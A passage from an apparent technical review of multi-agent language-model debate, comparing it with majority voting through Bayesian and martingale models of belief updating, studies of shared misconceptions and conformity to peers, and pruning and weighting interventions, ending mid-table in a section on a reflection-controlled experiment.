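The largest gain is Gemini's on LLMBar, which tests how well judges recognise that a response follows instructions. Its accuracy rises from 77.75% to 81.83%. The largest loss is Llama's on the sports statements, where accuracy falls from 81.80% to 74.00%. Debate gains an average of 0.3 points over all 22 comparisons.

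Most of the differences are within the margins of error. The paper calls its margins standard errors, but they are about twice as large as standard errors should be. On JudgeBench, for example, an accuracy near 60% on 620 pairs has a standard error of about 2 points, but the paper gives 3.85, so the figures are probably 95% margins. On that reading, only three of the 22 differences are larger than the combined margin of the two scores: Gemini's gain on LLMBar, and Llama's and Qwen's losses on the sports statements. Both methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect more differences.

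The gain on LLMBar is less certain than it looks. Its margins of error match a sample of about 1,200 judgments, but the dataset has 419 items, according to the paper. If the larger number comes from judging the same items repeatedly, the true margin is wider and the gain may fall within it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps most on complex tasks, where the agents' first judgments vary, and adds little on simpler ones, where the agents already agree. This fits the results on LLMBar, where all four models gained. It fits the sports statements less well, where Llama and Qwen lost 7.8 and 4.4 points instead of staying level. The model seems to matter as much as the task, because Gemini gained on every dataset.

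The losses are hard to reconcile with step 2 of the proof, in which the agents' average accuracy rises in every round. On the sports statements, debate ended below the 78.67% accuracy of a single Llama agent working alone. Debate scored lower than a single agent in five of the 22 comparisons. Either the proof's assumptions failed on those tasks or its conclusion doesn't follow from them, and the results don't show which.

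The gains don't show that the agents learned from one another either. A debate that ran for all ten rounds used 77 responses per question, while the vote used seven. Hu and colleagues didn't test agents that revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds, so some of Gemini's improvement may come from the repeated revision. They tested one other form of debate with Gemini, in which agents argue for assigned sides before a judge, and it scored below the majority vote on all five datasets they tried.

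To save computation, they also developed a rule that ends a debate once the distribution of correct judgments has barely changed for two rounds in a row. It stopped the debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by about one point at most. The rule depends on how many agents are right, so as described it works only on questions with known answers.

On JudgeBench, the number of correct agents varied widely at first, but after two rounds of debate most groups had either seven correct agents or none. Debate had brought the agents together on wrong answers as well as right ones. Hu and colleagues saw similar convergence on the other datasets.

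## What happens when most agents share a misconception?

Estornell and Liu introduced the latent-concept account of debate a year before Hu and colleagues used it to argue that debate beats voting. They warned that if most agents begin with the same false belief, debate is likely to settle on it. Their example is a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". All the agents correctly connect the song with West Virginia, but they also treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all give the same wrong answer and none can correct the others.

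### What counts as a misconception

In this account, a concept generates questions, and an agent works backwards from a question to the concept behind it. Take all the questions that a true concept θ* generates. An agent has a misconception if, for some wrong concept θ′,

P(question given θ′) > P(question given θ*)

on more than half of those questions. In other words, the agent finds the wrong concept a better explanation of most such questions than the true one. For example, an agent has a misconception if the usual wording of problems like the concert question suggests to it that it should take 20% off the reported number. Agents share the misconception if they have it about the same θ′.

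The definition covers only the fit between question and concept, not the agent's prior, so an agent with a strong enough prior for the true concept could meet the definition and still answer correctly.

### Why repetition wins

Estornell and Liu first consider a debate among copies of one model. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the probability that another round changes which concept the copies find most likely approaches zero, whether or not that concept is true. A very large set of responses makes every copy almost certain of one concept. The copies then base their next responses on that concept, and those responses support it again.

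The next theorem concerns similar responses, whoever wrote them. Suppose m responses all point most strongly to the same concept. As m grows and the other responses don't change, that concept alone comes to determine what an agent writes next, and the other responses and even the question lose their influence.

This happens because the update formula multiplies the likelihoods of all the responses, so each repetition counts as new evidence. Suppose a question favours the right reading by 1,000 to 1, and each wrong response favours the wrong reading by 3 to 1. Six wrong responses together favour the wrong reading by 729 to 1, which leaves the right reading slightly ahead. A seventh raises this to 2,187 to 1 and puts the wrong reading ahead by about 2 to 1. After eleven, the wrong reading leads by 177 to 1. If all eleven responses repeat one mistake, they should count once, and the right reading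 should still lead by 333 to 1.

The third result is that the agents' expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more of them share a misconception. The proof treats an agent with the misconception as an otherwise identical agent that has read one extra message favouring the wrong concept, θ′. Each such agent starts out leaning toward θ′, and its responses push the others the same way.

The theorem depends on the compared agents being otherwise identical, which the definition doesn't guarantee. For example, an agent could make three different mistakes, each on a third of the questions. It would always be wrong, but it would have no misconception by the definition, because no single wrong concept wins on more than half of the questions. Replacing it with an agent that has a misconception on 60% of the questions and is right on the other 40% would make the group more accurate.

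### One formula, two conclusions

Hu and colleagues' alignment assumption is that the question always favours the true concept, which reverses the inequality in the definition of a misconception. An agent with a misconception violates the assumption on more than half of the questions, so no agent can have a misconception if the assumption holds for every question. An agent can also violate the assumption without having a misconception, for example by preferring a wrong concept on only 30% of the questions.

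The concert question shows how much depends on this inequality. In the earlier calculation with five agents, the wording favoured the right reading by 2 to 1. The table adds a case in which it favours the wrong reading by 2 to 1 and everything else stays the same:

| Reading favoured by the wording | Agent's accuracy before one exchange | After | Majority's accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
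| Right | 58.3% | 60.2% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 41.7% | 39.8% | 34.7% | 33.3% |

The rows are mirror images because the formula treats the two readings alike. Debate strengthens whichever reading the agents already lean toward, and only the alignment assumption ensures that this reading is correct. In a very large group, the first vote in this example would almost always be right in the upper row and almost always wrong in the lower one, and debate would not change the result.

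The theorem about copies also casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' claim that accuracy rises in every round. In a large group of copies, the agents soon become almost certain of one concept, so further rounds change almost nothing.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

To test the effect of repetition, Estornell and Liu showed an agent eleven responses from other agents. They varied how many of those agents they instructed to argue for a target answer, and instructed the rest to argue for a different one. The more responses gave the target answer, the more likely the agent was to give it too. The models were GPT-3.5 and three small open models of the time.

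The target was "yes" for yes-or-no questions, option A for multiple-choice questions, the correct answer minus 30 for arithmetic, and a false answer for the TruthfulQA benchmark. "Yes" and option A are sometimes correct, so only the arithmetic and TruthfulQA targets reliably show whether an agent was misled. The experiment shows that agents move toward an answer when more of their peers give it, but a sensible reasoner would do that too, so it does not show that they move too far.

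Later experiments found large differences between models. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer a question, read bare answers from six simulated peers, and answer again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost any unanimous group, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

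Qu and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead models much more than correct peers help them. They compare unanimous peers with a mixed group, in which the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. But the mixed group already pushed models toward the truth, because three of its members gave the right answer while the other three each gave a different wrong one. Using it as the baseline exaggerates the harm from wrong peers and understates the help from correct ones. The models' wrong first answers also probably came from harder questions.

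In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), unanimous groups had much less influence. Twelve open models each faced seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer, and on average the models switched to it only 13.3% of the time. Telling them to reason step by step reduced this to 6.7%. Seven repetitions are evidently too few to outweigh the question for most of these models, although the theorem applies only in the limit of many repetitions.

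Soffer and colleagues also gave the agents meaningless group labels. A model in Group Blue adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when its peers were also in Group Blue, but 4.2% when they were in Group Green. The formula can explain this difference only if the models treat the labels as evidence of a peer's reliability, which these labels did not provide.

Agreement can be far stronger in real debates, where peers also give reasons. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of one small model debated hard questions for three rounds, and agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time.

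### How often debate overturns a wrong majority

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted how often debate reversed a majority among three copies of one model. Seven of their test runs used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on MMLU-Pro. Across these seven runs, debate corrected 226 of the 2,268 initially wrong majorities (10%) and turned 229 of the 6,210 initially correct majorities wrong (3.7%).

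The debates therefore did change some majorities, as three copies are far from the unlimited number in the theorem. But about nine in ten wrong majorities went uncorrected, and the corrections were nearly offset by correct majorities that became wrong. The seven runs ended with 154 more correct majorities than they started with, out of 9,000 questions, and that gain came from questions that had no majority at first. Debate helped these models settle disagreements but, on balance, did almost nothing to reduce the mistakes that most of them shared.

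The balance looks better in another set of 6,525 debates among small open models, in which debate corrected 804 wrong majorities and lost 251 correct ones. However, Li and colleagues broke ties in that count by taking the alphabetically first answer, so some of the 804 may have been three-way splits rather than shared mistakes.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, looked only at questions that at least two of three agents got wrong at first. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate reached the right answer on 17.65% of these questions in economics and 17.42% in engineering. Even these figures may overstate how often debate corrects shared misconceptions, because the agents who were wrong could have given different wrong answers.

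### Three interventions

Estornell and Liu proposed three changes to the responses that agents read between rounds:

- **Diversity pruning** keeps a fixed number of responses that differ most from one another.
- **Quality pruning** keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question.
- **Misconception refutation** has a model list the errors in a response and then rewrite it with as few changes as possible.

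Both kinds of pruning measure closeness with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The full method applies quality pruning first, then diversity pruning, then refutation.

In the experiment with eleven responses, diversity pruning down to five reduced the pull of the majority. Estornell and Liu then tested all three interventions with six copies of a model and ten rounds of debate. Their baseline, labelled "SoM", is ordinary debate, whereas Hu and colleagues use the same label for a majority vote. These are the accuracies on 3,406 high-school questions from MMLU, with margins of about 1.5 points:

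| Model | One agent | Ordinary debate | Diversity pruning only | Quality pruning only | Refutation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 74% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama-3 8B | 67% | 70% | 68% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama-2 7B | 41% | 47% | 40% | 43% | 50% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 65% | 58% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

Across four models and four datasets, the full method beat ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. Refutation alone won 11 comparisons. Diversity pruning alone won one and lost 13, and quality pruning alone won one and lost 12. Estornell and Liu expected some interventions to hurt performance when used alone, since they designed the three to work together.

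Diversity pruning weakens a majority whether the majority is right or wrong. Estornell and Liu prove that pruning makes debate less likely to end on the erroneous concept, but only when at least half of the agents share the misconception. On other questions it can discard good responses and keep bad ones because they are unusual.

The theorem that quality pruning makes correct answers more likely has a weaker basis. The proof shows that the selected responses have a smaller total distance from the question than all the responses combined. That would be true of any selection, even the worst, because it adds up fewer distances. If agents share a misconception, the responses that best fit their reading of the question may be wrong.

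Refutation adds a check that ordinary debate lacks, which probably explains why it helped by itself. The theorem behind it assumes that the rewritten response is closer to the truth than the original. This is plausible for an arithmetic slip, but a model that confuses Virginia with West Virginia may not correct the same mistake in another agent's response.

Estornell and Liu compared the full method only with ordinary debate and a single agent, so their experiments don't show whether it beats voting. Refutation also requires extra responses, which one could use for a larger vote instead. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the gains may be larger or smaller with current ones.

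Combining different models did not easily solve the problem either. Estornell and Liu ran ordinary debate with teams of three copies each of two models. In 12 comparisons, no mixed team beat six copies of whichever of its two models did better in debate.

### Later tests of pruning and weighting

Hu and colleagues tried diversity pruning on their judging tasks. After each round, they kept five of the seven responses, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. They did not see the improvement that Estornell and Liu had claimed. By a count of their published results, pruning raised the accuracy of debate in 10 of 22 comparisons and lowered it in 12, with an average loss of 0.4 points.

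They suggest that judging tasks offer too few possible answers and lines of reasoning for pruning to help. Their version of pruning also differed from the original, because it counted different answers instead of measuring differences in meaning. When only two answers are possible, any selection that contains both is as diverse as it can be. Pruning could therefore turn a five-to-two split into a four-to-one split, which increases the majority's share.

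A later method, described in *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), did better. A language model selects the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and passes them on unchanged. The method also shows agents a confidence score for each response and the result of the last vote. With four open models of up to eight billion parameters, it beat ordinary debate by an average of 2.1 to 9.7 points, depending on the model, and majority voting by 1.1 to 5.9. It also beat debates that added only the confidence scores or only the vote result by at least 1.1 points on average, so the selection itself probably helps.

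Pruning acts on peers' responses but leaves each agent's own bias in place. Jin and colleagues try to address both by giving agents a memory of past debates with known outcomes. An agent looks up similar debates before it answers, and it marks each peer's response as high or low confidence according to that peer's record. In the formula, m mistaken responses with a weight of one half count as m/2 responses. In the example where the question favoured the right reading by 1,000 to 1, that reading could then withstand twelve wrong responses instead of six, though a large enough majority would still outweigh it.

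On the questions that most agents first got wrong, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 17.65% to 29.41% in economics and from 17.42% to 27.10% in engineering. In engineering, the confidence marks seem to have helped the correct minority keep its answers. Agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 25.5% of the time with the marks and 41.0% without them. Across all questions in four benchmarks, the method averaged 60.7%, compared with 57.1% for ordinary debate and 59.3% for a majority vote over a similar number of samples. Part of its small lead over the vote may come from the memory, which gave the agents information about past outcomes that the voters didn't have.

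## Why does another Bayesian model find no average gain from debate?

In Hu and colleagues' model, some responses are much stronger evidence than others. Choi and colleagues built a model in which every response counts the same. Their agents also update by Bayes' rule, but on average they are exactly as likely to be right after debate as before it.

### A tally of answers

Each agent gives a weight to every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose an agent working on the concert question gives 40 a weight of 3 and 38.4 a weight of 2. Its belief in 40 is then 3/5, or 0.6.

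The agent produces a response in two random steps. It first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of proportions. The draws centre on the agent's beliefs and vary less when the total weight is large. The agent then picks an answer using the probabilities it drew. Over both steps, the chance that it answers 40 equals its belief, 0.6. This randomness represents how a language model gives different answers to the same question.

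After each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. For example, an agent might start with weights (3, 2) on the answers 40 and 38.4. If four of five agents answer 40 and one answers 38.4, its weights become (7, 3) and its belief in 40 rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but for an unusual purpose. It treats the answers as a sample and estimates how often agents like itself give each one, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate. It does not estimate which answer is true. Each answer adds 1 to its tally whether it is right or wrong, so right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones.

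### Why the average stays the same

Suppose five identical agents start with weights (3, 2) and all read one another. Each answers 40 with probability 0.6, so the expected number of correct answers is three. The expected new belief is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

The possible outcomes of one exchange are:

| Correct answers among five | Probability | New belief in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
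| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

Belief rises in about 34% of debates and falls in about 32%, but the falls are larger on average, and the two cancel exactly. This holds for any starting weights. If an agent with total weight W and belief p reads n answers that are each correct with probability p, its expected new belief is (Wp + np)/(W + n), which equals p.

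A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. One example is the share of each colour in Pólya's urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early luck has a lasting effect on the mixture, but each colour's expected share after the next draw is always its present share. Similarly, a debate that happens to begin with five correct answers moves belief to 0.8, and the expected belief then stays at 0.8.

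### When the theorem applies

Choi and colleagues' theorem requires an agent's belief in the correct answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition in every round. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets it, so in this model revising alone, like debating, produces no average gain or loss.

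The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line. The middle agent reads everyone, and each outer agent reads only itself and the middle agent. All start with weights (1, 1), and only the first agent answers correctly. Their beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is now above the average of the three, 0.383, so its expected belief falls in the next round.

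For agents that differ in ability, Choi and colleagues consider a collective belief, which is the total weight on the correct answer divided by the total weight on all answers. This is a martingale if all the agents have the same total weight and read one another. Suppose two agents have weights (4, 1) and (2, 3), with the correct answer first, so their beliefs are 0.8 and 0.4. Each reads both answers, of which 1.2 are correct on average. Their expected beliefs become 5.2/7 = 0.743 and 3.2/7 = 0.457. The weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses, so the average stays at 0.6.

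The lack of average gain depends on the two agents' weights having equal totals. If the stronger agent had weights (8, 2), its belief would still be 0.8, but it would change less after reading the same answers, and the two agents' average would rise to 0.612. Later models use this kind of imbalance to make beliefs drift toward the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by a confidence score that is higher for correct ones, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the responses.

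### A Bayesian that knows how reliable its peers are

Bayes' rule does not by itself make debate neutral. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and a peer with independent evidence chooses between the same two answers. The agent knows that the peer is right 60% of the time. If the peer agrees with the correct answer, the odds go from 3/2 to 9/4, a probability of 0.692. If the peer gives the wrong answer, the odds fall to 1, a probability of 0.5. The first case happens 60% of the time, so the agent's expected belief in the truth is

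0.6 × 0.692 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.615

In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent that added the same peer's answer to its tally would stay at 0.6 on average. With four such peers instead of one, the well-informed Bayesian would reach about 0.656, but the tallying agent would still average 0.6.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the general result. If an agent knows how probable each message is under each hypothesis, then

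expected belief in the truth = prior × sum over messages of P(message given truth)² / P(message)

The sum is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only if the messages carry no useful information. For the peer above, it is 0.6²/0.52 + 0.4²/0.48 = 1.026, which raises 0.6 to 0.615. The mathematician I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing, but none of the economists and statisticians Francetich and Kreps asked said they knew this version.

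Evidence can still mislead more often than it helps. In Francetich and Kreps' example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that it lands on five 20% of the time. If it is loaded, one throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her belief to 9.6%, and a 20% chance of showing a five, which raises it to 11.8%. Her average belief after one throw is 10.06%, slightly above where she began. Francetich and Kreps also show that a Bayesian agent who starts with a 60% belief in the truth has at most an 11% chance of ever falling below 1%.

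This is consistent with another basic fact about Bayesians, that they cannot expect their own beliefs to move in either direction, because the two facts use different averages. The agent with the 60% belief doesn't know whether its favoured answer is true. On average, its belief in that answer rises to 0.615 if the answer is true and falls to 0.577 if it is false. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, these average 0.6. An agent can therefore expect to learn something without knowing which way its belief will move. Choi and colleagues' result is stronger, because their theorem takes the average with the truth fixed.

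The disagreement with Hu and colleagues comes mostly from what each model assumes its agents know. Hu and colleagues' agents, like Francetich and Kreps', attach a likelihood to every response, so a response can favour the truth. But the guarantee holds only if those likelihoods are accurate, and they weren't in the earlier example, where five judges lost accuracy by debating.

An ideal Bayesian would not change its belief after hearing from a copy of itself that has no separate evidence. A tallying agent's belief stays the same only on average, and in any one debate it shifts randomly with the sample.

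### Individual accuracy and group accuracy

A neutral debate can still make the group worse, because the martingale property preserves the average agent's expected accuracy, not the accuracy of the majority vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. After a neutral debate that ends in full agreement, the group is right only 60% of the time.

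Some of this loss occurs even without full agreement. In the example with weights (3, 2), a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the agents debate and 66.7% after one exchange. A debate that raises belief from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the vote's accuracy by 26 percentage points, but one that reduces belief to 0.4 lowers it by 37.

On trap questions the effect reverses. In the earlier test, majority voting gives a group of five a score of 99.1% on ordinary questions and 5.8% on traps. A neutral debate that ends in agreement would return the group to a single agent's scores of 90% and 20%. The group would answer more traps correctly but lose the benefit of voting on ordinary questions, and its overall score would fall from 80.5% to 76%.

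An upward drift in belief doesn't guarantee a more accurate group either. Suppose five well-informed Bayesians each have independent evidence that makes them right 60% of the time. After exchanging answers, each would follow the majority and be right 68% of the time. Every member would improve, but the group would be exactly as accurate as a majority vote on their first answers.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the vote. If N independent agents are each right with probability p, and p is above one half, the majority is right with a probability of at least

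1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

The bound is very loose for small groups. For five agents who are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees a majority-vote accuracy of only 9.5%, while the true figure is 68%. A similar bound for larger sets of options requires the correct answer to be the most likely one. Neither bound applies to trap questions.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama 3.1-8B on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, grade-school word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common-sense questions, and judging which of two responses people preferred. They tried three forms of debate, each for two, three and five rounds. Agents read all the others' responses in the first form and only some of them in the second. In the third, a central agent combined the responses.

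| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates tended to do worse. When all the Qwen agents read one another, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Debate through a central agent scored below a single agent for both models.

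Qwen's average combines gains from debate on some tasks with losses on others. The best debate setting for each benchmark beat the vote on five of the seven. This comparison favours debate, because it uses the best of nine settings, chosen after the results were known, and some of the gains are tiny, such as two questions out of 126 in formal logic. But even one fixed setting, in which all agents read one another for two rounds, beat the vote on four benchmarks and tied on a fifth. The vote's overall lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%.

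The Llama results support debate less. The best Llama settings won on two benchmarks, by one question in formal logic and by 13 out of 300 in judging preferences.

With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, majority voting narrowly beat every form of debate on word problems and tied with the best form on sentence completion. Three GPT-4 agents did 0.7 points better with debate on common-sense questions, but no better on the other three benchmarks. Giving Qwen2.5-7B agents different personas helped debate on medical questions, where its best score was 84.2% against 82.4% for the vote, but the vote still led by 4.7 points on word problems.

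The method of extracting answers can change the result. On word problems, Choi and colleagues compared their own method, which asks agents to put the final answer in curly brackets, with the method from Du and colleagues' work:

| Method of extracting answers | Single agent | Debate, two rounds | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 66.2% | 75.3% | 67.0% |
| Curly brackets | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

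Debate beats the vote by 8 points with the earlier grading method but loses by 5 with the new one. The earlier program marked many correct responses as wrong because it could not find the answer in them. Some of debate's early reported advantage may therefore have come from agents writing their answers in a form that was easier for the program to read.

### Does accuracy really stay flat?

To test the martingale, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and described the results as essentially flat. But the published figures seem to start after the first exchange. Their first value for Qwen in arithmetic is 54.0%, while a single Qwen agent is right 81.4% of the time. On word problems, the values are 77.4% and 87.1%. If the figures do start after the first exchange, the flat curves leave out the largest change, which was a drop in accuracy during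 that exchange.

After two rounds of the arithmetic debates, agents averaged 48.8% accuracy, yet their vote was right 76% of the time. Their failures must have been scattered, so the agents probably didn't converge on one wrong number. Some may have stopped stating their answers in the required form.

The model's prediction seems to fit the five other benchmarks much better. Qwen's average accuracy was 67.2% when the agents worked alone and 67.4% after the first exchange, while Llama's rose from 57.4% to 59.2%. Accuracy stayed mostly level in later rounds too, although Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%.

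A more direct test was to rerun the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compare the agents' average accuracy before and after. Three rounds of formal logic with each model gave six changes, ranging from −0.5 to +2.3 points. Agents in these debates read only some of their peers' responses, so the theorem's condition didn't strictly hold, but average accuracy still changed very little.

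However, an average near zero could have several explanations. Agents might follow their peers at random, as the model assumes, or they might correct easy slips and adopt persuasive mistakes in equal numbers. The model also predicts too little agreement. The panel in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* was unanimous on nearly every case after one round. In the example with weights (3, 2), one exchange raises the chance that all five agents agree from 9% to only 12%. Very small starting weights make agents follow their peers more closely, but even then the chance would reach only about 25%.

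### Three ways to tilt the debate

If the tally favours neither side, debate needs something that does. Choi and colleagues tried three changes with Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Oracle:** once an agent gives the correct answer, it keeps that answer for the rest of the debate.
- **Conformist:** an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it.
- **Follower:** an agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30%, and otherwise answers afresh.

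In this comparison's five-round debates where all agents read one another, ordinary debate averaged 70.8%, the conformist version 75.2%, the follower version 75.8% and the oracle 82.9%. The conformist and follower versions did better in shorter debates, but their averages stayed below the 76.9% of a plain majority vote in every setting. Both rules seem to work mainly by keeping the debate from overturning the first vote, so they also preserve a misconception when most agents share it.

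The oracle relies on the answer key, so it shows only what perfect retention of correct answers would achieve. Part of its gain comes from more chances to guess. An agent choosing at random between two options has a 98% chance of picking the right one at least once in six attempts, and the oracle would then keep that answer. On the preference task, where the vote was right 48.7% of the time, the oracle reached 59.7% accuracy after five rounds.

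### Do language models update as Bayesians do?

Current models can follow Bayes' rule closely when a prompt states all the relevant probabilities. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol independent reports, and the models' estimates were almost exactly right before any instruction about counting sources.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify invented proteins from a series of experiments and gave them the probability of each result. Models that answered without reasoning first soon departed from Bayes' rule, and ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. Recent open models came close to the exact posterior with reasoning switched on. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could write and run code.

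How closely models follow Bayes' rule seems to depend on their ability and the length of the interaction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that this consistency declined as models played longer games.

In a debate, nobody supplies the probabilities. An agent must judge for itself how likely a peer would be to write a given response if the answer were wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied a similar situation by measuring a model's belief in each answer and then showing it a proposed one. They describe the result with the formula

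new odds = (old odds)ʷ × effect of the proposal

A Bayesian agent gives its earlier belief a weight of w = 1. On arithmetic questions, all nine models measured had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier beliefs too little weight. With w = 0.4, an agent that favours its own answer by 9 to 1 acts as though it favoured it by only 2.4 to 1, even before the proposal has any effect.

The models were also more easily persuaded by a wrong answer they already found plausible than by an unfamiliar one. Copies of one model tend to find the same mistakes plausible, so a peer's error is often one that an agent will find persuasive. The models also didn't reliably use their own checks. On logic puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. An agent that behaves this way could check 38.4 in the concert question, find that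 it fails, and still switch to it.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models update their beliefs like a Bayesian, whose change of belief should not be predictable from its starting belief. Another model read their reasoning and rated how strongly each one believed a claim at each stage. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. A Bayesian should score about zero, and a positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

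When one model reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The study also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. On questions about future events, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On value-laden questions, four were significantly positive, and on decisions about accepting academic papers, 11 were. The debate estimates were less precise, so the forecasting result is weak evidence that debate makes models Bayesian.

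The score is a limited test. An agent that never changes its mind scores zero, and a tallying agent, which learns nothing about the truth from its peers, also scores zero in expectation. A positive score could also come from a model that starts out too cautious and rightly becomes more confident, although He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with worse forecasts.

Models' confidence after a change of mind also looks unlike a Bayesian's. Agreement among independent peers should make an agent surer of the answer it adopts. Qu and colleagues found that models were slightly less confident after revising under unanimous peers than under divided ones, whether the revision was right or wrong. This may be because unanimous peers changed answers that the models had held more firmly. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports another departure, in which some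 families of models ended outside the range of the group's initial opinions. Averaging those opinions can't produce this result.

Simple rules do describe some groups of agents well. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 agents identify a film from descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new private tag and revised its belief, then read its neighbours' beliefs and revised again. The agents' beliefs closely followed a model that applies Bayes' rule to the private tag and then averages the neighbours' beliefs on a logarithmic scale. The averaging step ignores where those beliefs came from, but the agents still converged on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*, because new tags kept arriving. Copies of a model that debate a fixed question get no new evidence between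 rounds.

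## Do experiments show debate beating the vote and reducing shared errors?

In most experiments, debate between copies of one model scores within a few points of a vote. Whether it scores slightly higher or lower often depends on which vote the experimenters compare it with. Debate also makes the agents' remaining mistakes more alike.

### What debate must do to beat the vote

Suppose a vote on the first answers is right on a share V of the questions. Debate then rescues a share c of the wrong majorities and spoils a share l of the right ones. Its accuracy is

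V × (1 − l) + (1 − V) × c

which is greater than V only if

c / l > V / (1 − V)

If the vote is right 80% of the time, right majorities outnumber wrong ones four to one. To beat the vote, debate must therefore correct wrong majorities at a rate (c) more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones (l). A debate that corrects 20% of wrong majorities, for example, must overturn fewer than 5% of right ones. The ratio of c to l must exceed 9 when the vote is right 90% of the time, and 19 when it is right 95% of the time.

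In Li and colleagues' runs with reasoning models, debate corrected 10% of wrong majorities and turned 3.7% of right ones wrong, a ratio of 2.7. Because the first majorities were right 73% of the time, debate needed a ratio of just over 2.7 to break even, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same condition for individual agents. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of becoming right and a right agent has a 10% chance of becoming wrong. The ratio of these rates is 3, so the agents' accuracy moves toward 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, while those that start at 80% fall to 78%. The calculation unrealistically keeps both rates fixed however many peers are right, but it explains how the same debating behaviour can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

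A high ratio doesn't prove that agents learn from their peers. An agent that ignores its peers and answers afresh each round, with an 80% chance of being right, corrects 80% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones. Its ratio is therefore 4, which is just enough to keep its accuracy at 80%.

### A test with a reflection control

Batra and colleagues compared debate with a vote and with agents that revised their answers alone. They assembled 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, and 1,700 of these have a reference answer. Some reference answers are expected behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request, so accuracy here covers more than facts.

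Three copies of one model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In the reflection control, three copies revised their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
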